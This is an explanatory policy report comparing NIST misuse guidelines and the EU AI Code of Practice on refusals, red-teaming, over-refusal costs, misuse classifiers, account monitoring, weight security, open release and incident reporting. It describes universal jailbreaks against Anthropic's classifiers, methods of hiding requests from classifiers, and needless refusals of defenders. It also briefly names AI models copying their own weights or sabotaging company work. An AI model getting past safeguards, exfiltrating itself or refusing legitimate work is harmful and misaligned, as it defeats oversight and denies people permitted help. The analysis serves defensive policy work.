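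Kumar and colleagues conclude that current safeguards mostly recognise surface patterns rather than harmful intent. Their results are consistent with this, but counting answers can't show why a model gave them. Because the researchers tested commercial services, they also can't separate the effects of refusal training and any filters the companies run outside the model.

An unsafe answer may also have little practical use. The raters judged text, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, even chatbots without safety filters gave beginners no clear advantage on the core tasks. The percentages therefore measure how often safeguards fail, but not how much danger results.

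The paper also contains an inconsistency. The researchers added 180 pairs of requests from FORTRESS, an existing benchmark that matches each dangerous request with a harmless one and also covers explosives. They report results for both halves of the pairs, but their total of 11,400 answers is only large enough for one half. This doesn't affect the results from their own 200 requests, but the inconsistency and the company's commercial interest in finding weaknesses are both reasons to want the study repeated independently. The models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

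The wide gap between the models is probably the most reliable finding, since all ten faced the same requests. A standard that only required developers to "use refusal training" would treat the best and worst models the same. NIST's advice to rely only on safeguards backed by evidence is a better basis for a rule.

### Red-teaming the safeguards

Red-teaming can supply this evidence because, unlike a capability test, it measures how much help an attacker can get with the safeguards in place. NIST sets several conditions for a useful exercise:

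- The team has a clearly defined task, a measure of success, and an incentive to succeed.
- Its members have the necessary expertise, bring different perspectives and are independent of the developer, with no interest in a particular result.
- Its skills, time and resources match those of the attacker in the threat profile as closely as possible.
- It knows at least as much about the model and its safeguards as an attacker could find out.
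- The developer removes legal obstacles, for example by waiving terms of service that forbid attempts to misuse the model.

Few red teams can match a government or a large criminal group. NIST suggests compensating by giving the team more access to the model or dividing a hard task into smaller ones. A team's failure is then better evidence of how a stronger attacker would fare.

A hypothetical example shows why resources matter. Suppose a team tries 300 times to get a harmful answer and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1% per attempt. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the calculation ignores. A patient person could therefore still defeat a safeguard in an afternoon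 even if a small exercise found no way through it.

Developers also have to choose what the team tries to achieve. For weapons, a harmless substitute task is safer, but a model may not refuse a harmless request. NIST's condition is that the substitute must be at least as easy as the real task, including the difficulty the safeguards add. If the team fails at the substitute, the developer has good reason to think it would also fail at the real one. If the team succeeds, the developer still doesn't know whether the safeguards would have stopped a dangerous request.

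NIST recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary account to the model's weights, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. Developers can also test the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. Comparing the results shows how much protection each layer adds.

Gipiškis and colleagues recommend giving red teams the final version of a model before release, because late fine-tuning can introduce new weaknesses. As a separate, experimental measure, they list testing whether a published model's safety training survives fine-tuning. Someone may publish a new way past the safeguards after release, so NIST asks developers to consider in advance whether they would hear of it before the public does and how quickly they could fix it.

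The EU Code of Practice lists red-teaming as one possible evaluation method, but the list does not prescribe these conditions. The Code does require providers to review their safety framework if they have reason to believe it has become inadequate, for example because their safeguards have become much less effective.

### What do unnecessary refusals cost?

A model can also refuse too much. Gipiškis and colleagues describe how excessive safety training makes models decline safe requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem known as "over-refusal". People whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects, such as virologists, pesticide chemists and security engineers, are likely to encounter it most often because they use words that also appear in harmful requests.

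Stricter refusals stop more misuse but also block more legitimate work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 biology requests are malicious. A lenient model refuses 7 of these and 0.5% of the rest, or about 50 harmless requests. A strict model refuses 9 malicious requests and 5% of the rest, or about 500. The strict model therefore stops two more malicious requests but refuses about 450 more harmless ones. This may be a good trade-off if the requests are about starting an epidemic, but a poor one if the possible harm is small or the information is in any textbook.

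Developers can block less legitimate work by being strict only where legitimate use is rare. Examples in NIST's table of tasks include spreading a dangerous agent and evading biosecurity checks, so refusing help with them blocks almost no legitimate work. Developers may do better to offer laboratory assistance to vetted researchers than to refuse it to everyone.

In an introductory statement of principles, the EU Code of Practice encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this precision takes more technical effort. But its measure on safeguards sets no limit on needless refusals. NIST also sets no limit, but asks developers to consider the costs and benefits of their safeguards.

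Without a measure of over-refusal, a developer could improve its safety score by making its model less useful. The main comparison by Kumar and colleagues counts only unsafe answers, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Pairs of dangerous and harmless requests, like those in FORTRESS, let evaluators count both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. A standard could require developers to report both, with separate figures for biology, chemistry and security, so that good results in one field don't hide poor ones in another.

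### Why is cyber misuse harder to refuse?

The content of some weapons requests is a strong reason to refuse on its own, but whether to refuse a cyber request more often depends on who is asking and why. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may both ask a model to find weaknesses in the same code. A security tester may need a working demonstration of an attack to convince a client that a problem is real. The activity is legitimate if the system's owner has permitted it, which the model usually can't verify.

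NIST accepts that developers may not be able to prevent such misuse completely without blocking some harmless uses. It still sees value in making models less helpful with openly malicious requests, but advises developers to combine this with other measures, such as monitoring accounts or giving verified defenders early access. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because security research can look like an attack even across many requests.

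In a few cases, developers can avoid judging the user's intent. NIST's example is a visible mark on AI-generated video of a real person, which makes the video less useful for deceiving someone but barely affects many legitimate uses. There is no obvious equivalent for a list of flaws in a program, which is equally accurate whether the reader wants to fix them or exploit them.

Over-refusal can also weaken security directly. If a model refuses to examine a company's code, the flaws remain, and an attacker may find them with another model or without one. Refusing a biologist's request also delays work, but it does not usually leave a target exposed. Refusing as strictly as weapons requests require could therefore do more harm than good in routine security work, and a standard that set one refusal rate for both would probably be wrong for at least one.

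## Who is to get access, and how is use to be watched?

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and people reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). The developer can therefore screen all requests and answers, close accounts and decide who may use which features. These controls work outside the model, so they can still stop someone who has found a way round its refusals.

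The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists staged access and filtering of inputs and outputs among its examples of safety measures, but gives little detail on how either should work. NIST gives more detail, mostly in the appendices to its misuse guidelines.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text into categories such as "probably misuse" and "probably harmless". An input classifier checks a request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Each checks only half of the conversation, and an answer can look innocent without the request. An "exchange" classifier avoids this problem by checking the two together.

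NIST suggests that developers block or modify requests or answers that a classifier flags, and restrict users and organisations that misuse the model or try to get around its safeguards. It advises developers to support classifiers with human review where appropriate and to test them periodically, including by red-teaming. Its cyber appendix adds that developers should be able to update their detection tools quickly as attackers change their methods. Updating is usually easier with a separate classifier than with refusals, which are part of the model itself.

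### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare, which makes it hard to detect without disturbing many innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives one million requests a day and ten of them are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The results are:

- 10 × 0.99, or about 10, alarms for malicious requests
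- 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000, alarms for harmless requests

Only about ten of the 1,010 daily alarms, or about 1%, are real. Catching every malicious request would hardly change this percentage. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would cut daily alarms to about 510 and raise the percentage that are real to about 2%.

If the developer blocks every flagged request, about 1,000 people a day lose an answer they should have received. This may be acceptable for questions about weapons. Closing accounts on the same evidence would be much harder to defend, because about 99 of every 100 flagged requests are harmless.

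NIST therefore suggests detecting misuse in tiers, with inexpensive automated screening first and human checks on what it flags. If a check takes five minutes, 1,010 alarms a day would take about 84 hours to review, or 11 full-time reviewers. Checking all one million requests would take more than 10,000 reviewers. NIST expects the tiered approach to save resources, cover more traffic and improve privacy, since people read only a small part of the traffic.

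Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, they will confirm about 9 malicious requests and 20 harmless ones. Since most of these would be harmless, a developer would need more evidence, such as the account's history, before taking serious action.

False alarms, like needless refusals, mostly affect people who work with dangerous subjects. A developer that only counted alarms per account could rank a virologist among its most suspicious customers, which is one reason to find out who such users are.

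### Anthropic's CBRN classifiers

Anthropic developed classifiers to protect its models against CBRN misuse. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe three later designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The researchers paid red teams to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field, and tested them on eight CBRN questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as harmful if it was at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model.

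| Design | Serious weaknesses per million red-team queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 18.7 | About 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 100 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 8.8 | About 19 |
| Two stages with internal probes | Lowest of the four | Less than 2.5 |

Having a classifier read requests and answers together roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses but took more compute. A two-stage design helped offset the increase. A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one that takes three times as much compute to run. The average compute per exchange is then 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43% of what using the larger classifier every time would take. Newer models and more efficient software provided the rest of the reduction. The small classifier can be overcautious because the exchanges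 it flags get a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final design, the first check is a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes, so it needs almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The cost figures from both papers together suggest that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, although the papers tested different models.

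The red teams spent more than 1,700 hours testing the final design and found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. This is encouraging, but an attacker may need only one answer. The bounty programme for the two-stage design had also produced no attack that fully answered all eight, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and considerable effort. All the researchers work at Anthropic, so independent tests would make the results more convincing.

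Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of hiding requests and answers from the classifier. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce performance less.

The flag rate of 0.05% is comparable to the false-alarm rate in the invented example. No comparable figure exists for the 99% catch rate, because nobody knows how many malicious requests real traffic contains. Developers can measure detection only on attacks they know about, including those their red teams invent.

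### Watching accounts over time

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a plan spread over many requests. NIST notes in its cyber appendix that a user could ask for separate pieces of code that are malicious only in combination. It suggests requiring user accounts and looking for signs of misuse over longer periods.

Developers can't see all use of their models from their own servers. NIST advises them to ask companies that distribute their models to monitor use and share what they learn, and to follow public forums, news reports and security advisories. The EU Code of Practice requires providers that sign it to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and searching software repositories and known malware for patterns of use. A provider that builds its model into its own product must also monitor the model there.

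Unless the developer checks identities, a user it bans can open another account. Even with identity checks, an attacker can steal the account of someone who has passed them. This is a particular concern for cyber misuse, where the people the developer wants to keep out may be skilled at breaking into accounts.

Independent researchers who test safeguards look much like attackers. NIST recommends that developers publish a "safe harbor" policy promising not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. Without such a promise, better monitoring could drive away the people most likely to report its weaknesses.

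### Matching access to the task

For chemical and biological tasks, NIST gives examples of controls for three tiers of access.

| Type of capability | Example | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Combining information from many papers | Basic identity check and monitoring |
| Significant legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Laboratory assistance | Proof of institutional affiliation as well, with closer monitoring |
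| Very few legitimate uses | Spreading a dangerous agent | Highly restricted access, continuous monitoring and strong security |

NIST expects basic restrictions and identity checks to manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out people with little skill. A well-funded group could pass these checks with a front company or a recruited scientist. NIST therefore asks developers to predict how well each safeguard would work against each type of actor and to record how the prediction affected their decisions.

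The tiers depend on classifiers as well as identity checks. A biologist may ask for a summary of ten papers and then for help with a failed experiment, so the developer has to decide which tier each request belongs to. If a classifier mistook the summary request for a request for experimental help, the developer would wrongly ask the biologist for proof of affiliation.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so NIST asks developers to consider when to let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A developer could offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers, or screen the training data that customers upload. Classifiers that check only requests and answers would keep working on the fine-tuned model, but probes might become less reliable because fine-tuning changes the internal numbers they measure.

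If a model poses a severe enough risk, NIST extends the limits to the developer's own staff. The company can log employees' use of the model, give access to only some of them, or require several people to use it together. These limits also apply before release.

The EU Code of Practice requires providers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after a model's release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. This access must cover the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the test data without permission. Providers can normally delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days. NIST only asks developers to consider giving vetted researchers a model with fewer safeguards.

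### Release in stages

A developer can also widen access in stages. NIST suggests starting with a small audience or a weaker system, watching how people use it, and then expanding. The EU Code of Practice gives a similar example of a provider widening access in response to its monitoring. If serious misuse appears, the developer of a hosted model can return to an earlier version or withdraw the model.

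A staged release can give defenders a head start against cyber misuse. A model that is good at finding software flaws could go first to verified organisations, which would fix some of the flaws before attackers could use the model. NIST warns against expecting too much from this, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and install patches, and many old systems can no longer receive patches. A short head start may therefore achieve little. In a hypothetical case where defenders found 60% of the flaws during the head start and half of the affected systems installed the patches, only 30% of the original exposure would be removed.

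OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applied this approach to its GPT-6 Astra model. The company announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety policy. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

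OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but give its advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of "alpha testers" at first. It would then expand access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for approved defenders. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said a handful of partners would get the most advanced capabilities.

Other users would face trained refusals, classifiers, and later analysis to find and stop misuse. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk and monitors those accounts across conversations. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a classifier caught nine in ten of the remaining 8.5%, fewer than 1% would get through. This assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently, but a well-disguised request might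 fool both.

The limits soon began to change. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research. This is consistent with a staged release, although launching a specialised model does not open Astra's full capabilities to everyone.

### Privacy

People ask chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their employers' secrets, and a classifier has to scan all of these requests to find a few malicious ones. NIST tells developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring use. Its main practical suggestion is tiered detection. In the invented example, reviewers would read only about 0.1% of requests, but these would still include some 365,000 harmless ones a year.

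The EU Code of Practice mentions "privacy-preserving logging" as one possible monitoring method. Neither its measure on monitoring nor NIST's limits how long a developer may keep conversations, specifies which employees may read them, or requires the developer to tell users that their conversations have been read. Other laws may fill some of these gaps, particularly in the EU.

Monitoring over longer periods sharpens the conflict between detecting misuse and protecting users' privacy. A developer that deletes conversations after a week can't detect a plan developed over several months. It could keep a record of alarms instead of the full text, which would expose much less about users, but it would then miss a plan whose separate steps set off no alarm. Longer storage is easier to justify for capabilities that could cause mass casualties than for ordinary use. A standard could set storage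 periods accordingly and require a record of each time an employee opens a conversation.

### Who gets vetted?

A scientist at a large university can easily prove institutional affiliation, but this is hard for an independent researcher, a volunteer who maintains free software or a small firm in a country the developer doesn't know well. Strict vetting may therefore favour organisations that already have the most resources. The companies that joined OpenAI's programme in August 2026 included Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

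The developer also has a financial interest in who gets access. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose Astra's testers for commercial reasons, but its September announcement neither named the testers nor explained how it selected them, so outsiders had little basis for judging.

OpenAI has responded to concerns about cost with a subsidy. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published two days after the Astra announcement, it committed $1 billion to cheaper access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. The money could help a hospital or water company that can't afford the tools, but it does less for an independent researcher who can't pass the checks.

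A standard could require developers to publish their vetting criteria, decide applications within a fixed time and offer an appeal. The EU's rule on publishing criteria for outside evaluators is a precedent, but it doesn't cover customers. Publishing the criteria would also help attackers learn what to fake, so developers might keep some of their checks confidential.

### Defenders who need strong tools

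OpenAI acknowledged that its checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives figures that suggest how often models can refuse defenders. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of requests from defenders, and with 2.0% for users approved for Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for the more restricted Daybreak Red tier, complied with 95.0%. TechRadar couldn't verify the figures. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for reviewing code and finding flaws, so the test requests were probably riskier than most everyday defensive work. For those requests, approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference, and defenders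 needed Daybreak Red.

A separate tier would let vetted defenders do demanding work without opening the same tools to everyone, but it could also make each approved account more valuable to an attacker. If a developer approved 100,000 people and one in 10,000 was dishonest or had their account stolen, ten attackers would have a powerful model with few refusals. NIST's chemical and biological tiers address this by increasing monitoring as access widens. The same approach would suit cyber tools, though approved security researchers would have less privacy.

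## How are model weights to be protected, and what if they are published?

Classifiers, account checks and monitoring work only while the developer controls access to the model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls on their own or rented computers, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The developer cannot see their requests and has no account to close.

| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | Once someone else holds the weights |
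|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | The holder can leave them out |
| Identity checks and account bans | Work unless an attacker fakes or steals an identity | Have no effect |
| Monitoring | Covers requests to the developer's service | Only public traces remain, such as forum posts and known malware |
| Refusal training | Works until a user gets round it | The holder can fine-tune it away |
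| Filtered training data | Keeps some knowledge out of the model | Still helps, but the holder can train on the missing data |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Weights can leave a developer's control through theft or publication. A thief may keep the weights secret, sell them or leak them. Publication gives them to everyone at once, including security teams and researchers.

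### NIST's advice on theft

The third objective of the NIST misuse guidelines is to protect a model from unauthorised access "if necessary". NIST is mainly concerned with break-ins that give someone the weights, or other information that would help them rebuild the model. The guidelines deal separately with misuse of authorised access, such as a customer getting round a model's refusals from an ordinary account.

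The developer first assesses how much a theft would add to misuse risk and how likely one is. NIST suggests considering:

- the motives and skill of people who might want the model
- how well the company follows established cybersecurity practice
- the threat from insiders, including employees who work with an outside attacker
- the results of exercises in which testers try to break into the company's systems

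The developer then adopts protections that match the risk and reassesses the risk as they take effect. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so NIST also asks these companies to protect the weights and to agree with developers on how much security a model needs.

Beyond ordinary security measures, NIST asks for extra protection against the copying of very large amounts of data, because weights are unusually big files. A model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has one terabyte of weights. An attacker who can send out one gigabyte per second would need about 17 minutes to copy them. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving the security team far longer to notice.

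A limit on traffic is less effective against an "extraction attack", in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out part of its weights or to train an imitation. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

To prevent theft by insiders, NIST suggests giving fewer people access to the weights, or using "two-party control", under which no one can reach them alone. As a made-up example, suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights if they could. Among 200 people with access, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Among 20 people, it is about 2%. If two-party control means that a theft requires two willing people among those 20, the chance falls to about 0.02%. The last figure assumes that employees decide independently, which would not be true if one recruited another or an outsider blackmailed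 both.

NIST also advises developers to build a model that relies on secrecy only if theft is sufficiently unlikely. A company with excellent controls on its customers but a poorly protected network would therefore have to fix the network before building such a model. NIST doesn't say how low the risk of theft has to be.

The level of security a developer needs depends on who would want the model. NIST writes in its chemical and biological appendix that developers may not need the highest level unless they have identified sophisticated attackers with large resources. NIST sets a higher bar in the cyber appendix, because people who want to misuse a model for hacking may already be able to break into the company that made it. It asks developers that rely on controlling access to consider whether their security would stop every likely attacker, potentially including governments.

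### The attacker in the EU Code of Practice

Providers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must set a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers their protections are meant to stop. It must cover insiders, outside groups that don't work for a government, and any other attackers the provider expects.

The Code defines the outside groups as having roughly the ability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation, and major existing infrastructure for attacks, but no existing access to the company. This definition closely follows one of five attacker categories in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that both NIST and the Code cite.

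A common definition gives the AI Office something to measure companies against, which the NIST guidelines lack. But the definition leaves out government hackers, so a provider has to plan for them only if it expects them. Defending against a government is very expensive, which gives providers an incentive to conclude that they won't face one. The security goal must also take into account what the provider's models can do, so a provider whose model has strong offensive cyber capabilities would struggle to justify that conclusion.

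The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior managers, disgruntled staff, industrial spies and accidental leaks. It also includes AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage or sabotage the company's work.

### What providers must do to protect weights

An appendix to the Code lists the required protections under five headings:

- General security includes multi-factor login, filters for suspicious email, rules on portable storage devices and regular software updates.
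- For stored weights, the provider keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy. It encrypts the weights, sets alerts for copying to unapproved devices, and restricts who can enter data centres.
- For weights in use, it authorises only the people and software that need access, checks these permissions at least every six months, and looks for weaknesses in any software that can reach the weights.
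- Against insiders, it runs background checks on people who could get access, trains staff to report suspicious behaviour, isolates models from other systems, and checks training data for signs of tampering.
- To confirm that all this works, it uses measures such as simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and a security team that responds to alerts.

These duties begin during development, when theft could give an attacker a model without safeguards. Providers can introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. They can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

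A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from such a model when a better one is available for free. But the Code doesn't specify whether the model must be weaker in every field. A model could be worse than an open-weight rival at most tasks but better at virology. Since the Code's measures are to be interpreted in light of their purpose, a provider should probably make the comparison separately for each systemic risk.

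### How much comes from existing security standards?

NIST builds on two of its own general security documents. Special Publication 800-53 catalogues security and privacy controls for information systems. These include screening staff and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, so developers don't have to invent these measures for AI. The Secure Software Development Framework covers how to write and maintain software safely, and NIST has published a companion to it for generative AI and dual-use foundation models.

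Under the misuse guidelines, a developer can adopt the controls in these documents as protections and treat its compliance with them as evidence of how likely a theft is. This evidence is limited, because a company may have every recommended control on paper and still lose its weights to a skilled attacker. That is one reason to test the defences with simulated break-ins as well.

The EU Code of Practice asks providers to report how far their protections align with international standards or other relevant guidance, and gives the RAND report as an example. It doesn't require certification to any security standard.

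### ETSI's standard protects the AI system

The European standards organisation ETSI has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. An earlier version was a technical specification, but it became a full European standard around the start of 2026, so it is a consensus standard in the strict sense, unlike the NIST guidelines and the EU Code of Practice.

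The standard has thirteen principles covering a system from design to disposal. They address threats such as corrupted training data and hidden instructions in text that a model reads. Some of them, such as tracking and protecting valuable assets, also make it harder to steal weights.

EN 304 223 barely addresses cyber misuse. If a customer with a valid account uses a well-protected model to plan an attack on a hospital, the AI system has not suffered a security breach. A developer could therefore meet the standard and still sell a model that readily helps attackers. The standard is voluntary and does not appear to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for that Act.

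### Can a developer take back published weights?

NIST suggests that developers who want to publish their weights first offer the model through a hosted service to learn about its effects. It warns that once weights are widely available, options for withdrawing the model or preventing further sharing and modification are "severely limited".

A hosting platform can delete its own copy of the weights but not the copies people have already downloaded. If 10,000 people have the weights and 99% of them delete the files on request, 100 copies remain, and anyone with one can share it again.

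A hosted trial also shows only how people use the model while its safeguards are on, but an attacker with the weights would remove them. The developer therefore needs to test a version without safeguards before deciding whether to publish the weights, even if the trial went well.

NIST suggests that after publishing a model's weights, developers keep a channel for reporting misuse and work with hosting platforms to deal with versions intended for harmful purposes. It also asks developers to plan how evidence of misuse will affect their future models when they can't reduce access to the current one. These steps may slow the spread of a harmful version, but they can't stop someone who already has a copy from using it.

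### Marginal risk as the test for release

NIST doesn't advise against publishing weights in general. As with other releases, the test is marginal risk, so a model that is no more useful to attackers than existing open-weight models would probably pass.

The comparison is harder when the nearest equivalent is a hosted model. Suppose a company wants to publish a model as good at finding software flaws as a rival's hosted one. Benchmarks would show no added capability, but the rival's customers face identity checks, classifiers and refusals, while users of the published model could remove any safeguards it had. A fair baseline is the help an attacker can get from the hosted model with its safeguards on, which may be far less than its benchmark score suggests.

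NIST cites a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, as a source for both main arguments in this dispute. One is the idea of measuring marginal risk, which can favour publication, and the other is the warning that developers can't undo a release, which favours caution. A developer has to consider both.

### What the EU Code asks of open-weight providers

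The EU Code of Practice has no separate rules for open-weight models. The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the provider publishes them, since anyone can then obtain them without stealing them. The other commitments still apply, and several are harder to meet.

The requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning is harder to meet for open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model can also use classifiers and account checks, but an open-weight provider has to rely mostly on safeguards built into the model, and tamper-resistant training is still experimental. The Code mentions withholding the weights at first as one possible safety measure, which resembles NIST's advice.

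If a model's risks become unacceptable after release, the Code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. A provider of an open-weight model can stop distributing it, but recalling it is practically impossible. Requiring a wider safety margin before publication would therefore make sense, although the Code does not set one specifically for open weights.

The provider must also keep monitoring the model after publishing the weights, although it can't see private use and has to rely on user feedback and public evidence of misuse. Publication can make outside evaluation easier, because researchers no longer need the provider's permission to test that version.

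### Do open weights help defenders?

Open weights have advantages for security work. A hospital or power company can use the model to examine its own code without sending that code to an outside firm, and a security researcher doesn't need a developer to approve an account. The model also keeps working if its developer changes its prices, tightens its refusals or goes out of business.

Published weights also benefit researchers, who can look inside the model, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Much work on making safeguards harder to remove requires the weights, because researchers need them to test whether fine-tuning defeats a new method.

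The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI development, sent NIST a detailed response to the first draft of the guidelines in September 2024. In a short notice, the Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft, but it doesn't list them. The second draft emphasises marginal risk more and adapts its advice for open-weight developers, and both changes suit supporters of open release. However, many other groups also commented, so it is hard to say how much influence the Alliance had.

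The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, welcomed the second draft's fuller guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. This guidance matters for open release because many of the benefits go to people other than the developer. The group did not argue for or against open weights, but it wanted platforms such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, to set norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk. Such norms could help users compare models, but they would not stop anyone from altering one.

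The Center for Democracy & Technology also warned against monitoring that gives developers indiscriminate access to users' conversations. It prefers techniques that show developers only anonymous, aggregated data. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer keeps conversations private from the developer, but it also lets attackers avoid this monitoring.

### The case against removable safeguards

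The argument against publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities is that one capable person can remove its safeguards and share the altered version with people who lack the skill to do so. Safeguards that stop most users may not be enough when a weapon could kill thousands of people.

Tests of biological and chemical capabilities remain unreliable, which makes the decision to publish weights harder. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can add a classifier, but an open-weight developer has to judge the risk correctly before publication. NIST advises developers to leave a larger safety margin when the possible harm is severe or poorly understood.

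The case for holding back weights is probably stronger for models that give substantial help with biological weapons than for those that find ordinary software flaws. A security team can use an open-weight model to find and repair the same flaws an attacker is looking for. A vaccine researcher also benefits from a capable biology model, but can usually get that help through a hosted service with identity checks, and helping researchers doesn't quickly make the public immune. The case is less clear for a model that can attack well-protected systems on its own, because many organisations take months to install a patch.

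A standard could require developers to judge an open release by what the model can do after a competent attacker has removed its safeguards. This would avoid a general rule for or against open weights. Most models would pass, since they give little help with weapons even when they don't refuse requests. Developers could still offer models that failed through a hosted service.

### How long does holding back the weights help?

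A company that keeps its weights private delays attackers only until another company publishes an equally capable model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at roughly four to eight months. This estimate is for general ability, and the gap on cyber tasks may be different.

Even a short delay helps if defenders use it. If the gap is six months and a company gives security teams early access to a hosted model in January, attackers can run a similar model without restrictions from about July. Six months may be long enough to repair widely used software, but it is very little time to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

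The gap also affects how long the security duties in the EU Code of Practice last. Under the Code, a provider no longer has to protect a hosted model's weights once an open-weight model overtakes it. With the same six-month gap, a leading model could lose this protection within a year of its release. This makes sense if the open-weight model is at least as useful to attackers, but a provider that relied on general benchmarks could drop its protections too early.

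## Which incidents are to be reported, to whom and how soon?

Providers that sign the EU Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Under the NIST misuse guidelines, each developer decides which events to report, to whom and how soon.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated public authority of a particular event. The misuse guidelines mostly cover information sharing, while the EU Code of Practice includes a duty to report incidents.

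### Preparing for an incident

In its misuse guidelines, NIST asks developers to build a response process before they need one. Developers are to assign responsibility for each part of the response and plan for plausible new kinds of misuse, for example by working out which safeguards they could strengthen at short notice. They are also to rehearse the response if the risk justifies it. A drill might reveal that nobody on duty at the weekend has the authority to switch off a feature, or that the company has no contact at the public health agency.

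Developers should also open channels for reporting misuse and problems that could lead to it. NIST recommends policies that protect and reward people who report, and a formal process for settling concerns from employees, contractors and the public. Under the guidelines, developers also keep an internal summary of possible limits in their tests and safeguards, weaknesses in their risk management, and errors they have found in their own published statements. Outside assessors would find this record very useful, but the guidelines do not recommend sharing it with them.

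The EU Code of Practice says more about employees who go to the authorities. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives a competent authority information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

### Researchers who find flaws

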